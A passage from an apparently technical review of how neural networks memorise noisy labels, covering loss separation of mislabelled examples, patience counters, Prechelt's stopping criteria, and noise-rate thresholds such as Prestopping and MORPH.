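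Accuracy also fell when Baygorrea and Gomes repeated the experiment with stochastic gradient descent, with a gradually falling learning rate, with weight decay, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Averaged over the four noise rates, test accuracy ended 36 to 40 points below its peak in every case. These networks were all multilayer perceptrons, but Yuan and colleagues saw the same order of events in a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, which began to fit large numbers of mislabelled examples only after its test error had reached its minimum.

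### Why the peak comes before M rises

On MNIST, test accuracy peaked five to eight epochs before M reached 10%. Part of this gap comes from how M works. At ρ = 0.4, 24,000 images are mislabelled, so when M reaches 10% the network already predicts the wrong label for 2,400 of them. M also counts an image only after the wrong label has become the top prediction. In the worked example, the model had fitted 14% of the noise while M was still zero. A small shift is enough to change the predicted class of test images near the boundary between two classes, so some of these predictions can change before M starts to rise.

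The network's confidence can help indicate when the hidden stage begins. With 40% symmetric noise, a model has lowered the loss as far as the shared pattern allows once it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the true class. Baygorrea and Gomes measured an average top confidence of 0.61 at about epoch 6, one epoch after test accuracy peaked. From then on, most of the possible reduction in loss had to come from fitting details specific to individual examples.

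Networks also tend to stop predicting the true class of a mislabelled image before they fit its wrong label. At ρ = 0.8, the share of mislabelled images for which the network predicted neither the true class nor the wrong label reached 36% around epoch 16 and fell to 3% by epoch 200. M does not count these images, although the network has already stopped classifying them correctly.

Predictions for correctly labelled examples also become less stable. Yuan and colleagues counted how many of these examples had been classified correctly by their ResNet-18 in every one of the last eight epochs. After the turning point, fewer than half had been. In the identity, this instability lowers a, which hides some of the rise in M.

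The usual order doesn't hold for every task. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the correct ones, both in networks with too few weights to fit everything and in networks with more than enough. The lead was larger at lower noise rates. The paper used full-batch training, where every step averages over the whole training set, and it attributes the effect to a stronger training signal from each wrongly labelled example. The task may also contribute. Training on one photograph of a ship helps a network label another, whereas neighbouring sums in modular arithmetic have different answers, so the shared pattern has less of an early advantage over the noise.

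### The loss of mislabelled examples

Loss can separate mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones while the network still relies on the shared pattern. Suppose that it has learned how often each label occurs in each true class and nothing about individual examples. With symmetric noise and C classes, it puts 1 − ρ on the true class and ρ/(C−1) on each of the others. A mislabelled example then has a higher loss than a correctly labelled one by

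$$\log\frac{(1-\rho)(C-1)}{\rho}$$

Before memorisation begins, mislabelled examples have a higher loss than correctly labelled ones. With ten classes and symmetric noise, the gap is 3.6 at a noise rate of 0.2, 2.6 at 0.4 and 0.8 at 0.8. Under pair-flip noise it is log((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the noise rate, which gives only 0.4 at ρ = 0.4. Memorisation closes the gap because the network becomes more confident in each wrong label until the loss on that example is low too.

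Baygorrea and Gomes measured this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the separation is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. They averaged each image's loss over the first 10, 25 or 50 epochs.

| Epochs averaged | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
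|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.977 |
| First 25 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.846 |
| First 50 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.722 |

Losses over ten epochs separate correctly labelled from mislabelled images almost perfectly, even when 80% of the labels are wrong. The scores for 50 epochs still include the early losses, so they overstate how well the losses at epoch 50 alone would separate the images. The separation depends on comparing the network's prediction with the given label. When the researchers ignored the given label and ranked images by the network's confidence in its top prediction, the AUROC over ten epochs was only 0.61 to 0.69.

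The early separation also appears on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset than MNIST. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) found that after ten epochs, correctly labelled images had lower losses on average than mislabelled ones, at both 40% and 80% noise. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) compared margins on CIFAR-100 with 10% noise. A margin measures how far a network favours the given label over the others, and the paper averaged it over training. The distributions for correct and wrong labels were distinct but overlapped moderately. Some correctly labelled images are hard, and a network learns them about as slowly as it memorises wrong labels.

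The losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples don't always separate. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) added 20% or 40% noise to the labels of SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and found that the two groups' losses coincided during training. With two classes and 40% noise, the formula gives a gap of only 0.4, which ordinary variation between sentences could easily hide. At 20% noise, the gap would be 1.4, so the small number of classes probably isn't the whole explanation.

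Using a pretrained model does not guarantee that the losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples will separate either. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model whose weights stayed fixed. The loss distributions of correctly labelled and mislabelled images overlapped by 53 to 61%, where 100% would mean identical distributions. The overlap was largest at 40% asymmetric noise, which included melanomas labelled as ordinary moles. DINOv2 produces similar features for the two, so the classifier's loss is only slightly higher for a wrong label than for a correct one. The fixed features also compress all the losses into a narrow range.

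### Held-out loss can rise while accuracy holds

Loss on held-out examples often rises before accuracy falls, because accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first, while cross-entropy also depends on the probability it gives the true class. Suppose a network classifies 75% of held-out examples correctly, giving the true class a probability of 0.7 on those and 0.1 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.84. With more training, these probabilities might change to 0.99 and 0.001. Accuracy is still 75%, but the loss has roughly doubled to 1.73, almost all of it from the misclassified examples.

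Training keeps raising a model's confidence even after it classifies every training example correctly. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) followed a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, that had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300. Between epochs 300 and 350, the number of training examples in the highest confidence range still grew, because higher confidence in correct predictions lowers the training loss further. Held-out loss rises when the model also becomes this confident in wrong predictions on new examples.

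The CIFAR-10 run in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) is a typical case. Validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13. From epoch 6 to epoch 9, training loss fell by more than 60%, while validation accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 73.6%. The paper concludes that the minimum of validation loss is often a better stopping point than a later epoch with similar accuracy. Stopping there makes sense if the model's confidence scores matter, but the gain in accuracy was small.

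In language models, accuracy can improve while held-out loss gets worse. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports on an ordinary language model with a billion parameters, trained for 64 epochs on the same 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its held-out loss fell and then rose. On multiple-choice questions, its loss on the correct answers also rose, but its loss on the wrong answers rose faster. The model's choice is the answer with the lowest loss, so its accuracy kept improving.

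An average loss can also depend heavily on a few examples. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced rising validation loss to a small group of examples with extremely large losses, while accuracy held steady or improved. It also cites an analysis that divides validation loss into refinement error, which depends on how well the outputs distinguish the classes, and calibration error, which depends on how closely confidence matches how often the predictions are correct. Validation loss can rise because calibration gets worse, even while the classes become easier to tell apart.

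Wrong held-out labels make the problem worse. In the earlier calculation for 40% noise, even a classifier that always predicts the true class had a much higher loss at a confidence of 0.99 than at 0.6. A rise in held-out loss alone is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. A fall in accuracy as large as the one on MNIST is much stronger evidence.

### Pair-flip noise and the chance level of M

M itself can be misleading, because a network may predict a wrong label by accident. Baygorrea and Gomes calculated the chance level of M, the value that it would have if predictions did not depend on which examples carried wrong labels. For a 4 labelled "5", the chance of a match is the share of all 4s that the network predicts as 5. M_chance is the average of these shares over all mislabelled examples. The corrected measure is

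$$\kappa = \frac{M - M_{\text{chance}}}{1 - M_{\text{chance}}}$$

Under symmetric noise at rates up to 0.8, the chance level after one epoch was at most 0.02. Under 40% pair-flip noise, it was 0.19 and M was 0.21. The network predicted the next digit for about a fifth of the images, whether or not their labels were wrong, and κ was only 0.02. Pair-flip noise causes this confusion because each digit's true label is only 20 percentage points more common than its one wrong label.

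Without the correction, memorisation seems to start much earlier than it really does. At 40% pair-flip noise, the uncorrected measure M reached 10% after 1.8 epochs, while the corrected measure κ took 6.9 epochs. At 10% pair-flip noise, the two measures reached 10% at nearly the same time, after 9.2 and 9.7 epochs.

Training accuracy barely registers this kind of error. If the network predicts the next digit for a share q of every class and is otherwise right, then a = 1 − q, M = q, and

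$$\text{training accuracy} = 1-\rho-q(1-2\rho)$$

Under pair-flip noise at ρ = 0.4, a network that mistakes 19% of the digits for their paired class has a training accuracy of 56%, compared with 60% for a perfect classifier. Under symmetric noise, with the same number of errors spread evenly over the other classes, training accuracy would be 49%. A plateau close to 1 − ρ is therefore much weaker evidence of a good classifier under pair-flip noise than under symmetric noise.

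### Learning rates and data augmentation

The second rise in training accuracy depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. With Adam at a constant rate and symmetric noise, none of the MNIST networks with wrong labels reached 99.9% training accuracy, the study's criterion for interpolation. At ρ = 0.8, M was still only 0.975 after 400 epochs. When the learning rate fell gradually over the run, the networks did interpolate at noise rates up to 0.6. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent interpolated in every run even at a constant rate, typically after 113 to 122 epochs with noisy labels.

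Large learning rates may keep disturbing the network's fit to labels it has only just learned, while smaller ones let that fit settle. Many training recipes cut the learning rate sharply at fixed epochs. This can make training accuracy jump, which can look like the start of memorisation even though the schedule determined the timing.

Data augmentation changes the training inputs at random, for example by cropping or mirroring each image differently in every epoch. The network then can't rely on an exact set of pixels to recall a wrong label, which tends to delay memorisation. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* tested a similar method on text, though without wrong labels, by hiding random tokens from a language model that saw the same billion tokens 96 times. Hiding 10% of the tokens clearly improved the model's results, but hiding too many made the results collapse.

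Augmentation also affects how to read the training curve. Software often reports accuracy averaged over an epoch's batches, measured on altered images while the weights are still changing. Altered images are usually harder, so the value of a can stay well below 1 and the curve can flatten below 1 − ρ. Baygorrea and Gomes avoided part of this problem by evaluating the whole training set after each epoch.

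### Errors that people make

Human labelling errors make memorisation harder to see in the loss and accuracy curves than random errors do, because some of them follow patterns that a network can learn. Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on their human labels for CIFAR-10, and on synthetic noise with the same average transition matrix. They counted an image as memorised when the network gave any class a confidence above 0.95. At all three noise rates (9%, 17% and 40%), the network became this confident in wrong predictions more easily with human labels. Test accuracy was also lower than with synthetic noise, by 4.4 points at the 9% rate and 6.0 points at 17%. However, their count does not distinguish between memorising a wrong label and learning a mistaken rule.

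Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, separated the two by leaving examples out. They defined the memorisation of example i, with input x_i and given label y_i, as

$$\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where h is the trained network. If it predicts the label only when the example was in its training set, the difference is large. To estimate both probabilities, they trained 1,500 ResNet-34 networks on the human labels with 17% noise. Each network went without a random 30% of a pool that contained the wrong labels and as many correct ones. They repeated the procedure for synthetic noise.

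More of the human errors than of the synthetic ones had both probabilities above 0.6. For these examples, the network usually predicted the wrong label even when it had never seen them. Many of the images formed tight clusters. One cluster consisted of deer that annotators had often labelled "horse", although some of the animals look like moose. However, a larger share of the synthetic errors had low memorisation scores overall, because the networks often failed to learn those labels even when the examples were in the training set.

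A learned mistake such as "this kind of deer is a horse" counts towards M, although the network has not memorised it. It can raise M at the same time as a, so training accuracy may pass 1 − ρ without a clear pause. The loss on these mislabelled examples also falls early, which makes them hard to flag. To create a harder test, Lim and colleagues gave wrong labels to whole clusters of similar CIFAR-10 images. At a noise rate of 35%, test accuracy was 4.5 to 9.0 points lower than with a more common synthetic noise that places errors near class boundaries, both for ordinary training and for the specialised methods they tried.

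When label errors come from web searches, test accuracy can fall very little after its peak. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected web images for the classes of two datasets, Mini-ImageNet and Stanford Cars, and had people check whether each search label was correct. They replaced up to 80% of the training images with wrongly labelled web images and compared the results with symmetric noise at the same rates. The drop from peak to final accuracy grew large as the rate of symmetric noise increased. It was considerably smaller under web noise, and close to zero on Stanford Cars.

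Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn the shared pattern first under web noise. Their accuracy figures are also consistent with the possibility that networks could still learn the classes first and memorise the errors later. For networks trained from scratch on Stanford Cars, peak accuracy averaged 78% over all noise rates with web noise and 54% with symmetric noise. Many of the web images resemble the class they are labelled as, so memorising them may do little harm. It would then be hard to tell from test accuracy when memorisation began.

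## How plateau detection and patience counters work

Most training software uses a patience counter to decide when to stop. The counter tracks one metric and ends the run once that metric has gone long enough without improving. This works well when the metric is measured on correctly labelled held-out examples. It is much less reliable with training accuracy or training loss, because both keep improving while a network memorises wrong labels.

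### The algorithm

Let s_t be the monitored quantity after epoch t, negated if it is a loss so that higher values are better. The user chooses a minimum improvement δ, a patience T and, if the curve is jagged, a smoothing window of w epochs. The algorithm stores the best value so far, b, and a counter, c, which starts at zero.

1. Train for one epoch and measure s_t. With smoothing, replace it with the average of the last w measurements.
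2. If s_t is greater than b + δ, set b to s_t, save a checkpoint and reset c to zero.
3. Otherwise, add 1 to c.
4. If c has reached T, stop and restore the saved checkpoint. If not, return to step 1.

The minimum improvement δ keeps trivial gains from resetting the counter. Training continues only while s rises by more than δ within every T epochs, so it stops if s rises more slowly than roughly δ/T per epoch.

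Apicella and colleagues define the version without smoothing or a minimum improvement. If ℓ(e) is the loss on the validation set after epoch e, training halts as soon as there is an epoch ê for which

$$\ell(\hat e + h) \ge \ell(\hat e) \quad \text{for every } h = 1, \dots, T$$

and the rule keeps the checkpoint from ê. Because of the "≥" sign, a tie does not count as an improvement. If T equals the total number of planned epochs, the rule never stops early and simply picks the best checkpoint of the whole run.

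Software defaults can differ from this description. In Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, *EarlyStopping* monitors validation loss with a default patience of zero, so training ends at the first epoch without improvement. Unless the user asks to restore the best checkpoint, the model keeps the weights from the last step of training, according to the TensorFlow documentation, and these come from after the best epoch. In the MNIST experiment with 40% noise, test accuracy peaked around epoch 5, so a patience of 10 without restoring would return a network from about epoch 15, when memorisation was already under way.

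### Prechelt's criteria

The simplest rule stops training as soon as validation error is higher than at the previous check. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, showed why this can stop training too early. One of his validation curves had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The first deep minimum came at epoch 45 and the best one at epoch 205. It is generally impossible to tell from the beginning of such a curve whether a rise in error is temporary.

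Prechelt compared three families of rules. The first measures how far the validation error E_va has risen above its lowest value so far, E_opt, in per cent:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right)$$

The rule GL₂ stops training when the generalisation loss (GL) exceeds 2. The second family, UP, divides training into strips of five epochs. UP₃ stops training when validation error has risen in three successive strips, however small the rises. A patience counter instead compares each value with the best so far. If the error zigzags above its lowest value, the patience counter keeps counting, but each fall from one strip to the next resets UP.

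The third family, PQ, divides GL by a measure of training progress:

$$P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\text{mean training error over the last } k \text{ epochs}}{\text{lowest training error over the last } k \text{ epochs}} - 1\right)$$

A rise in validation error may still reverse while training error is falling quickly. All the rules return the weights with the lowest validation error. As a backstop, training also ends after 3,000 epochs or when progress falls below 0.1, which is itself a plateau rule on the training error.

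The comparison covered 12 small problems with between 214 and 7,200 examples, 12 network designs and 1,296 training runs. The table shows 6 of the 14 rules. Time and test error are relative to GL₂, and the last column gives the share of runs in which a rule reached the lowest validation error of all 14.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
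| GL₂ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL₅ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ₃ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP₈ | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Slower rules lowered the test error by about 4% and took about four times as long. The slowest rules trained for more than twice as long as they needed to reach the checkpoint they returned. Prechelt concluded that fast rules are better unless a small gain in accuracy is worth a large increase in training time. Prechelt's companion chapter *Early Stopping* adds that in real use one would then put the validation examples back into the training set and retrain from scratch for the length of time the rule had found.

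None of these experiments added wrong labels, and PQ relies on Prechelt's assumption that overfitting does not begin until training error is falling slowly. Label noise breaks this assumption. Take a validation error 4% above its lowest value. If training error has fallen only from 1.500 to 1.496 over the last five epochs, in equal steps, progress is 1.3 and the quotient is about 3, enough to trigger most versions of the rule. If it has fallen from 1.50 to 1.30 because the network is memorising wrong labels, progress is 77 and the quotient is 0.05. At that pace, even the most sensitive version, PQ₀.₅, would not stop training until validation error was 38% above its minimum. The rule would still return the right checkpoint, but only after a lot of unnecessary training. PQ remains in use, and the JuliaHub documentation lists it as a stopping criterion with a default threshold of 0.75.

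### Monitoring loss or accuracy

Apicella and colleagues tested whether a patience counter should follow validation loss or validation accuracy when the goal is high test accuracy. The February 2026 version of their study used 52 tabular datasets, such as medical records and credit applications. They trained networks with one hidden layer in nine sizes, from 0.3 to 50 weights per training example, for up to 20,000 epochs. For each combination of dataset and size, they split the data into training and test sets in ten ways and held out 15% of the training data for validation. They compared the test accuracy of the selected checkpoint with the best test accuracy at any epoch.

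The table shows the share of the 468 combinations in which the selected checkpoint was not significantly worse than the best one. All the networks in the table trained with cross-entropy.

| Monitored quantity | Patience 10 | Patience 50 | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation cross-entropy | 5.98% | 4.91% | 5.56% |
| Validation accuracy | 0.43% | 0.43% | 2.56% |

With accuracy and a patience of 10, the selected checkpoint passed this test in only 2 of the 468 combinations, compared with 28 for loss. Apicella and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of accuracy, which changes only when a prediction flips. It therefore often stays the same from one epoch to the next, especially on a small validation set. With 20 validation examples, accuracy can only change in steps of 5 percentage points. Every tie adds to the patience counter, even if the network is becoming more confident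 in the true classes.

The low percentages probably make both criteria look worse than they are. Each selected checkpoint is compared with the highest test accuracy among as many as 20,000 epochs, so it can at best tie. A statistical test will then flag even a tiny gap if it appears in most of the ten splits. The figures are good evidence that loss did better than accuracy under this test, but they don't show by how much.

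A later version of the study measures the size of the gap and gives different advice. It keeps the 26 datasets with at least 1,000 examples, adds image classification with a ResNet-50 and uses a patience of 20. The target metric itself, such as accuracy, was usually the best criterion for choosing among the checkpoints of a finished run. A loss was often better than the target metric for deciding when to stop, although no single criterion was best in every case. These results suggest that stopping and choosing a checkpoint are separate decisions. A program can use validation loss to end the run and validation accuracy to pick the checkpoint, though Apicella and colleagues leave tests of such combinations to future work.

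The study added no label noise to its datasets. If some validation labels are wrong, loss also penalises confidence in the true class on those examples, so it may lose its advantage as a stopping signal.

### A training curve at 40% noise

Someone without a clean validation set might use the same counter on training accuracy. The invented run below has a noise rate ρ of 0.4 and a minimum improvement of 0.005. As in the MNIST curves, accuracy rises quickly, flattens just below 1 − ρ = 0.6, and then rises again.

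| Epoch | Training accuracy | Gain over best so far | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.587 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.591 | 0.004 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.591 | 0.004 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.591 | 0.004 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.660 | 0.040 | 0 |

With a patience of 3, training stops after epoch 6 and the rule returns the checkpoint from epoch 3. Epochs 4 to 7 have slightly higher training accuracy, but none beats 0.587 by the required 0.005. If the network has learned the classes by epoch 3, this is a good result.

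With a patience of 5, the counter reaches 4 at epoch 7 and returns to zero at epoch 8. Each later epoch resets it. By epoch 10, training accuracy is 6 points above the 60% that a perfect classifier would score, so the network must have memorised at least 15% of the wrong labels (0.06/0.4). The counter will not reach 5 until training accuracy stops rising, and by then the network may have fitted nearly all the wrong labels.

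A little memorisation is enough to keep the counter from running out. If accuracy on the correctly labelled examples stays constant, M has to rise by only 1.25 percentage points over five epochs to lift training accuracy by 0.005. At a noise rate of 5%, M would have to rise by 10 points, so the same minimum improvement makes the rule much more sensitive to memorisation when the noise rate is higher.

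A patience of 5 would have worked with a larger minimum improvement. With δ = 0.02, the gain of 0.013 at epoch 8 doesn't count, so the counter reaches 5 and the rule again returns epoch 3. But that setting would also end a run in which the network was still learning the classes and gaining 0.003 per epoch. Choosing δ well requires some idea of how fast the network will learn the classes and how fast it will memorise the noise.

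### What extra patience costs

When the patience counter tracks held-out accuracy and the program restores the best checkpoint, the main drawback of longer patience is extra computing time. Longer patience only adds candidates, and a later checkpoint replaces the saved one only if its held-out accuracy is higher. If the held-out labels are clean, memorisation lowers that accuracy, so the checkpoint from near the peak stays saved as training continues. A later checkpoint may score higher by chance, but the resulting error is usually small when the validation set is large. In some runs test error falls a second time, and extra patience can then improve the result.

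Well-tuned early stopping can save days of work when models train for days on eight or more graphics processors, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

When the patience counter tracks training accuracy, extra patience can lower test accuracy, and restoring the "best" checkpoint doesn't help. In the invented run, the counter rises for four epochs during the flat stretch, so training with a patience above 4 continues past it. After that, the checkpoint with the highest training accuracy is the one that has memorised the most. In the MNIST runs at 40% noise, training accuracy ended at 98.7%, when test accuracy was far below its peak. Restoring the checkpoint with the best training accuracy would have returned a network from close to the end.

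A user who saves every checkpoint can look for the flat stretch after the run has finished. This isn't possible with the standard algorithm, which keeps only one checkpoint and overwrites it each time the monitored quantity improves.

### Why training loss flattens so late

Monitoring training loss is worse than monitoring training accuracy, because the loss may not pause between learning and memorisation at all. Under symmetric noise with C classes, the lowest average loss that a network can reach from the shared pattern alone is

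$$h(\rho) + \rho\ln(C-1), \qquad h(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This gives the 1.55 calculated earlier for ten classes and 40% noise. Baygorrea and Gomes use this quantity to work out how much of the information in the noisy labels comes from the true classes and how much from the noise. With ten classes, a network that guesses uniformly has a loss of 2.30. Learning the true classes can reduce the training loss to about 1.55, and reducing it further requires memorisation.

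| Noise rate | Lowest loss from the shared pattern alone | Reduction from learning the pattern | Reduction from memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 1.55 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 1.99 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 2.26 | 2% | 98% |

At a noise rate of 0.4, two thirds of the possible reduction in training loss still remains when the network has learned everything useful. The loss would plateau there only if memorisation started very slowly. One of the rules that Baygorrea and Gomes tested stops at the first epoch where training loss has fallen by less than 1% over the previous five epochs. When the average loss is 1.55, a mislabelled example has a loss of about 3.1, so completely fitting one in 80 of the wrong labels would lower the average by 0.0155, or 1%, which is enough to keep the rule from stopping training. In their experiments, this rule lost 12 to 65 percentage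 points of test accuracy, about as much as training to the last epoch.

Training accuracy can stay flat while the loss falls, because partly fitting a wrong label lowers the loss before it changes the prediction. In the earlier fixed-kernel example, training accuracy stays at exactly 80% between t = 3 and t = 9.4, but the squared loss falls by 47% as the model gradually fits the noise. After the model learns the shared pattern, the loss falls at a constant rate of about 10% per unit of time, so a rule that requires a smaller relative change before stopping would never stop training.

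In a real network, the loss flattens only once little is left to fit. When Baygorrea and Gomes trained networks with stochastic gradient descent, those with clean labels reached training losses of 0.03 to 0.003 at epochs 11 to 30, while those with noisy labels took until epochs 88 to 200 to reach the same losses.

A threshold that suits one noise rate can fail badly at another. Raising the threshold from 1% to, say, 3% over five epochs might catch the slowdown earlier. But at a noise rate of 0.8, learning the entire shared pattern lowers the loss by only 2%, so this rule could stop training before the network had learned the classes.

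### Stopping too soon

A short patience reduces the risk of missing a flat stretch, but it makes the rule more likely to stop on a random dip. Suppose held-out accuracy over six epochs would be 0.700, 0.731, 0.724, 0.729, 0.742 and 0.755. With a patience of 2 and no minimum improvement, training stops after epoch 4 and the rule returns the model from epoch 2, although accuracy would have reached 0.755 by epoch 6. Restoring the best checkpoint only partly makes up for this, as the documentation of the software package *path_boost* (2026) notes for a related method. It cannot recover the better models that further training would have produced.

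Smoothing can prevent this mistake without a longer patience. If the rule averages each measurement with the one before it, the values from epoch 2 on are 0.716, 0.728, 0.727, 0.736 and 0.749. Only one epoch now shows no improvement, so training continues. Averaging w measurements divides the typical size of independent fluctuations by √w. It can't remove errors that persist from epoch to epoch, such as those from a validation set that happens to contain unusually hard examples.

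Smoothing delays stopping because each average includes older values. On the invented training curve at 40% noise, a three-epoch average with a patience of 3 and a minimum improvement of 0.005 stops training after epoch 8 instead of epoch 6, and keeps epoch 5 instead of epoch 3. The delay is harmless here because epoch 5 is still in the flat stretch. Baygorrea and Gomes smoothed a different signal, the share of training examples whose predicted class changes between epochs, and found that every two extra epochs in the averaging window delayed the chosen stopping point by about one epoch. At 80% noise, where test accuracy falls quickly after its peak, the loss in test accuracy was 1.1 percentage points without smoothing and 5.6 with a five-epoch window.

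If the patience counter tracks performance on held-out data, a user who is unsure can choose a long patience, though this takes more computing time. If it tracks training accuracy, the patience has to be longer than any pause while the network is still learning the classes, but no longer than the flat stretch before memorisation. The lengths of the pauses and the flat stretch depend on the dataset, the noise rate and the learning rate. If the longest early pause is at least as long as the flat stretch, no patience value works, and the user has to change the smoothing or the minimum improvement instead.

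## Stopping rules that read the training accuracy curve

A patience counter tracks how long training accuracy stays flat, but not the level at which it flattens. A network that has learned the classes and memorised nothing has a training accuracy of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the noise rate. If ρ is known, training can therefore stop when accuracy reaches that level. Other rules are based on a change in the shape of the curve and don't require ρ.

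### The noise-rate threshold

*How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method called Prestopping. Training stops at the first epoch where training accuracy is at least the fraction of labels that are correct, so the threshold is 60% if 40% of the labels are wrong. The rule assumes that the network fits every correct label before it fits any wrong one.

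By the accuracy identity, training accuracy equals 1 − ρ whenever

$$(1-\rho)(1-a) = \rho M$$

where a is the accuracy on correctly labelled training examples and M the memorised fraction. The left side is the share of the training set that has correct labels the network still gets wrong. The right side is the share that has wrong labels the network has fitted. The threshold is exact only if both are zero. Otherwise, each correct label that the network has not yet learned must be offset by a memorised wrong one before training stops. The table shows M at the moment when training accuracy reaches 1 − ρ.

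| Accuracy on correctly labelled examples | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 45% | 20% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 15% | 6.7% |

Hard examples therefore cause the most harm when few labels are wrong. With ρ = 0.1, a network stuck at 95% accuracy on the correct labels memorises almost half of the wrong ones before the rule stops training.

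A wrong estimate of ρ shifts the stopping point further. Suppose the true noise rate is 0.4. An estimate of 0.35 sets the target at 65%, so if a is 0.95, M is 20% when training stops, instead of 7.5% with the correct estimate. An estimate of 0.45 sets the target at 55%, so if the network has memorised nothing, training stops when it has learned about 92% of the correct labels.

Because the curve is nearly flat around 1 − ρ, small errors in the estimate of ρ can move the stopping point by several epochs. In the invented run used earlier to illustrate patience, training accuracy was 0.587 at epoch 3, 0.591 at epoch 7 and 0.600 at epoch 8. With the correct noise rate of 0.4, the rule stops that run at epoch 8, after the flat stretch has ended. With an estimate of 0.42 it stops at epoch 3, and with 0.35 at epoch 10, so slightly overestimating the noise would be the safer mistake here.

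In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs with 40% label noise, the threshold would probably have stopped training between epoch 5, when test accuracy was near its peak, and epoch 12, before most of the memorisation happened.

### Where precision and recall cross

Prestopping also defines the ideal stopping point for cases where the true labels are known. Song and colleagues count an example as fitted if its given label is the network's most common prediction for it over the last ten epochs. Recall is the share of correctly labelled examples that the network has fitted, and precision is the share of fitted examples whose labels are correct. Recall usually rises during training while precision falls, and the proposed stopping point is where they cross.

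In the notation used here, and ignoring the ten-epoch history,

$$\text{recall} = a, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,a}{(1-\rho)\,a+\rho M}$$

Precision and recall have the same numerator, but precision divides it by training accuracy and recall divides it by 1 − ρ, so they are equal exactly when training accuracy is 1 − ρ. The threshold therefore finds the crossing even if the network has fitted some wrong labels and missed some correct ones. But the crossing may not be the best place to stop, because having equal numbers of fitted wrong labels and missed correct labels doesn't guarantee that test accuracy is at its peak.

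After the stopping point, Prestopping goes back to the saved network and continues training only on examples that the network has fitted, updating this selection as it learns. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, Prestopping with the noise-rate threshold, and an extended version that also corrects labels, had test errors 5.1 to 17.0 percentage points lower than other noise-robust methods under pair-flip noise and 0.3 to 17.3 points lower under symmetric noise. These gains come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how good the threshold is as a stopping rule.

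In the same study, choosing the stopping point with 1,000 clean validation images generally gave lower test error than using the threshold. The threshold assumes that the model learns the correct labels first. Song and colleagues attributed the difference to this assumption not holding perfectly, and expected that stopping a little earlier would help.

*Robust Learning by Self-Transition for Handling Noisy Labels* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, describes MORPH, a method that doesn't require knowing ρ. After each epoch, MORPH fits two bell curves to the losses of the training examples. It calculates each example's probability of belonging to the curve with the higher average loss, and uses the mean of these probabilities as the estimated noise rate. When the number of fitted examples reaches the estimated number of correct labels, MORPH switches to training on selected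 examples, much as Prestopping does.

To test the switching point, the researchers shifted the estimate by 5 or 10 percentage points. A higher estimate means an earlier switch. The table gives test errors in per cent at a noise rate of 40%.

| Dataset and noise | 10 points higher | 5 points higher | As estimated | 5 points lower | 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 8.71 | 8.37 | 8.01 | 9.39 | 9.75 |
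| CIFAR-10, pair-flip | 7.53 | 6.20 | 6.34 | 7.43 | 8.08 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 29.8 | 28.5 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip | 28.3 | 27.2 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 28.9 |

MORPH's unshifted estimate of when to switch gave the best result in three cases and nearly the best in the fourth. On CIFAR-10, switching late hurt results more than switching early, while on CIFAR-100 neither direction was consistently worse. All the differences are below 3 points, but plain early stopping might be more sensitive to timing, because MORPH can still drop memorised examples after the switch and learn correct labels that it had missed.

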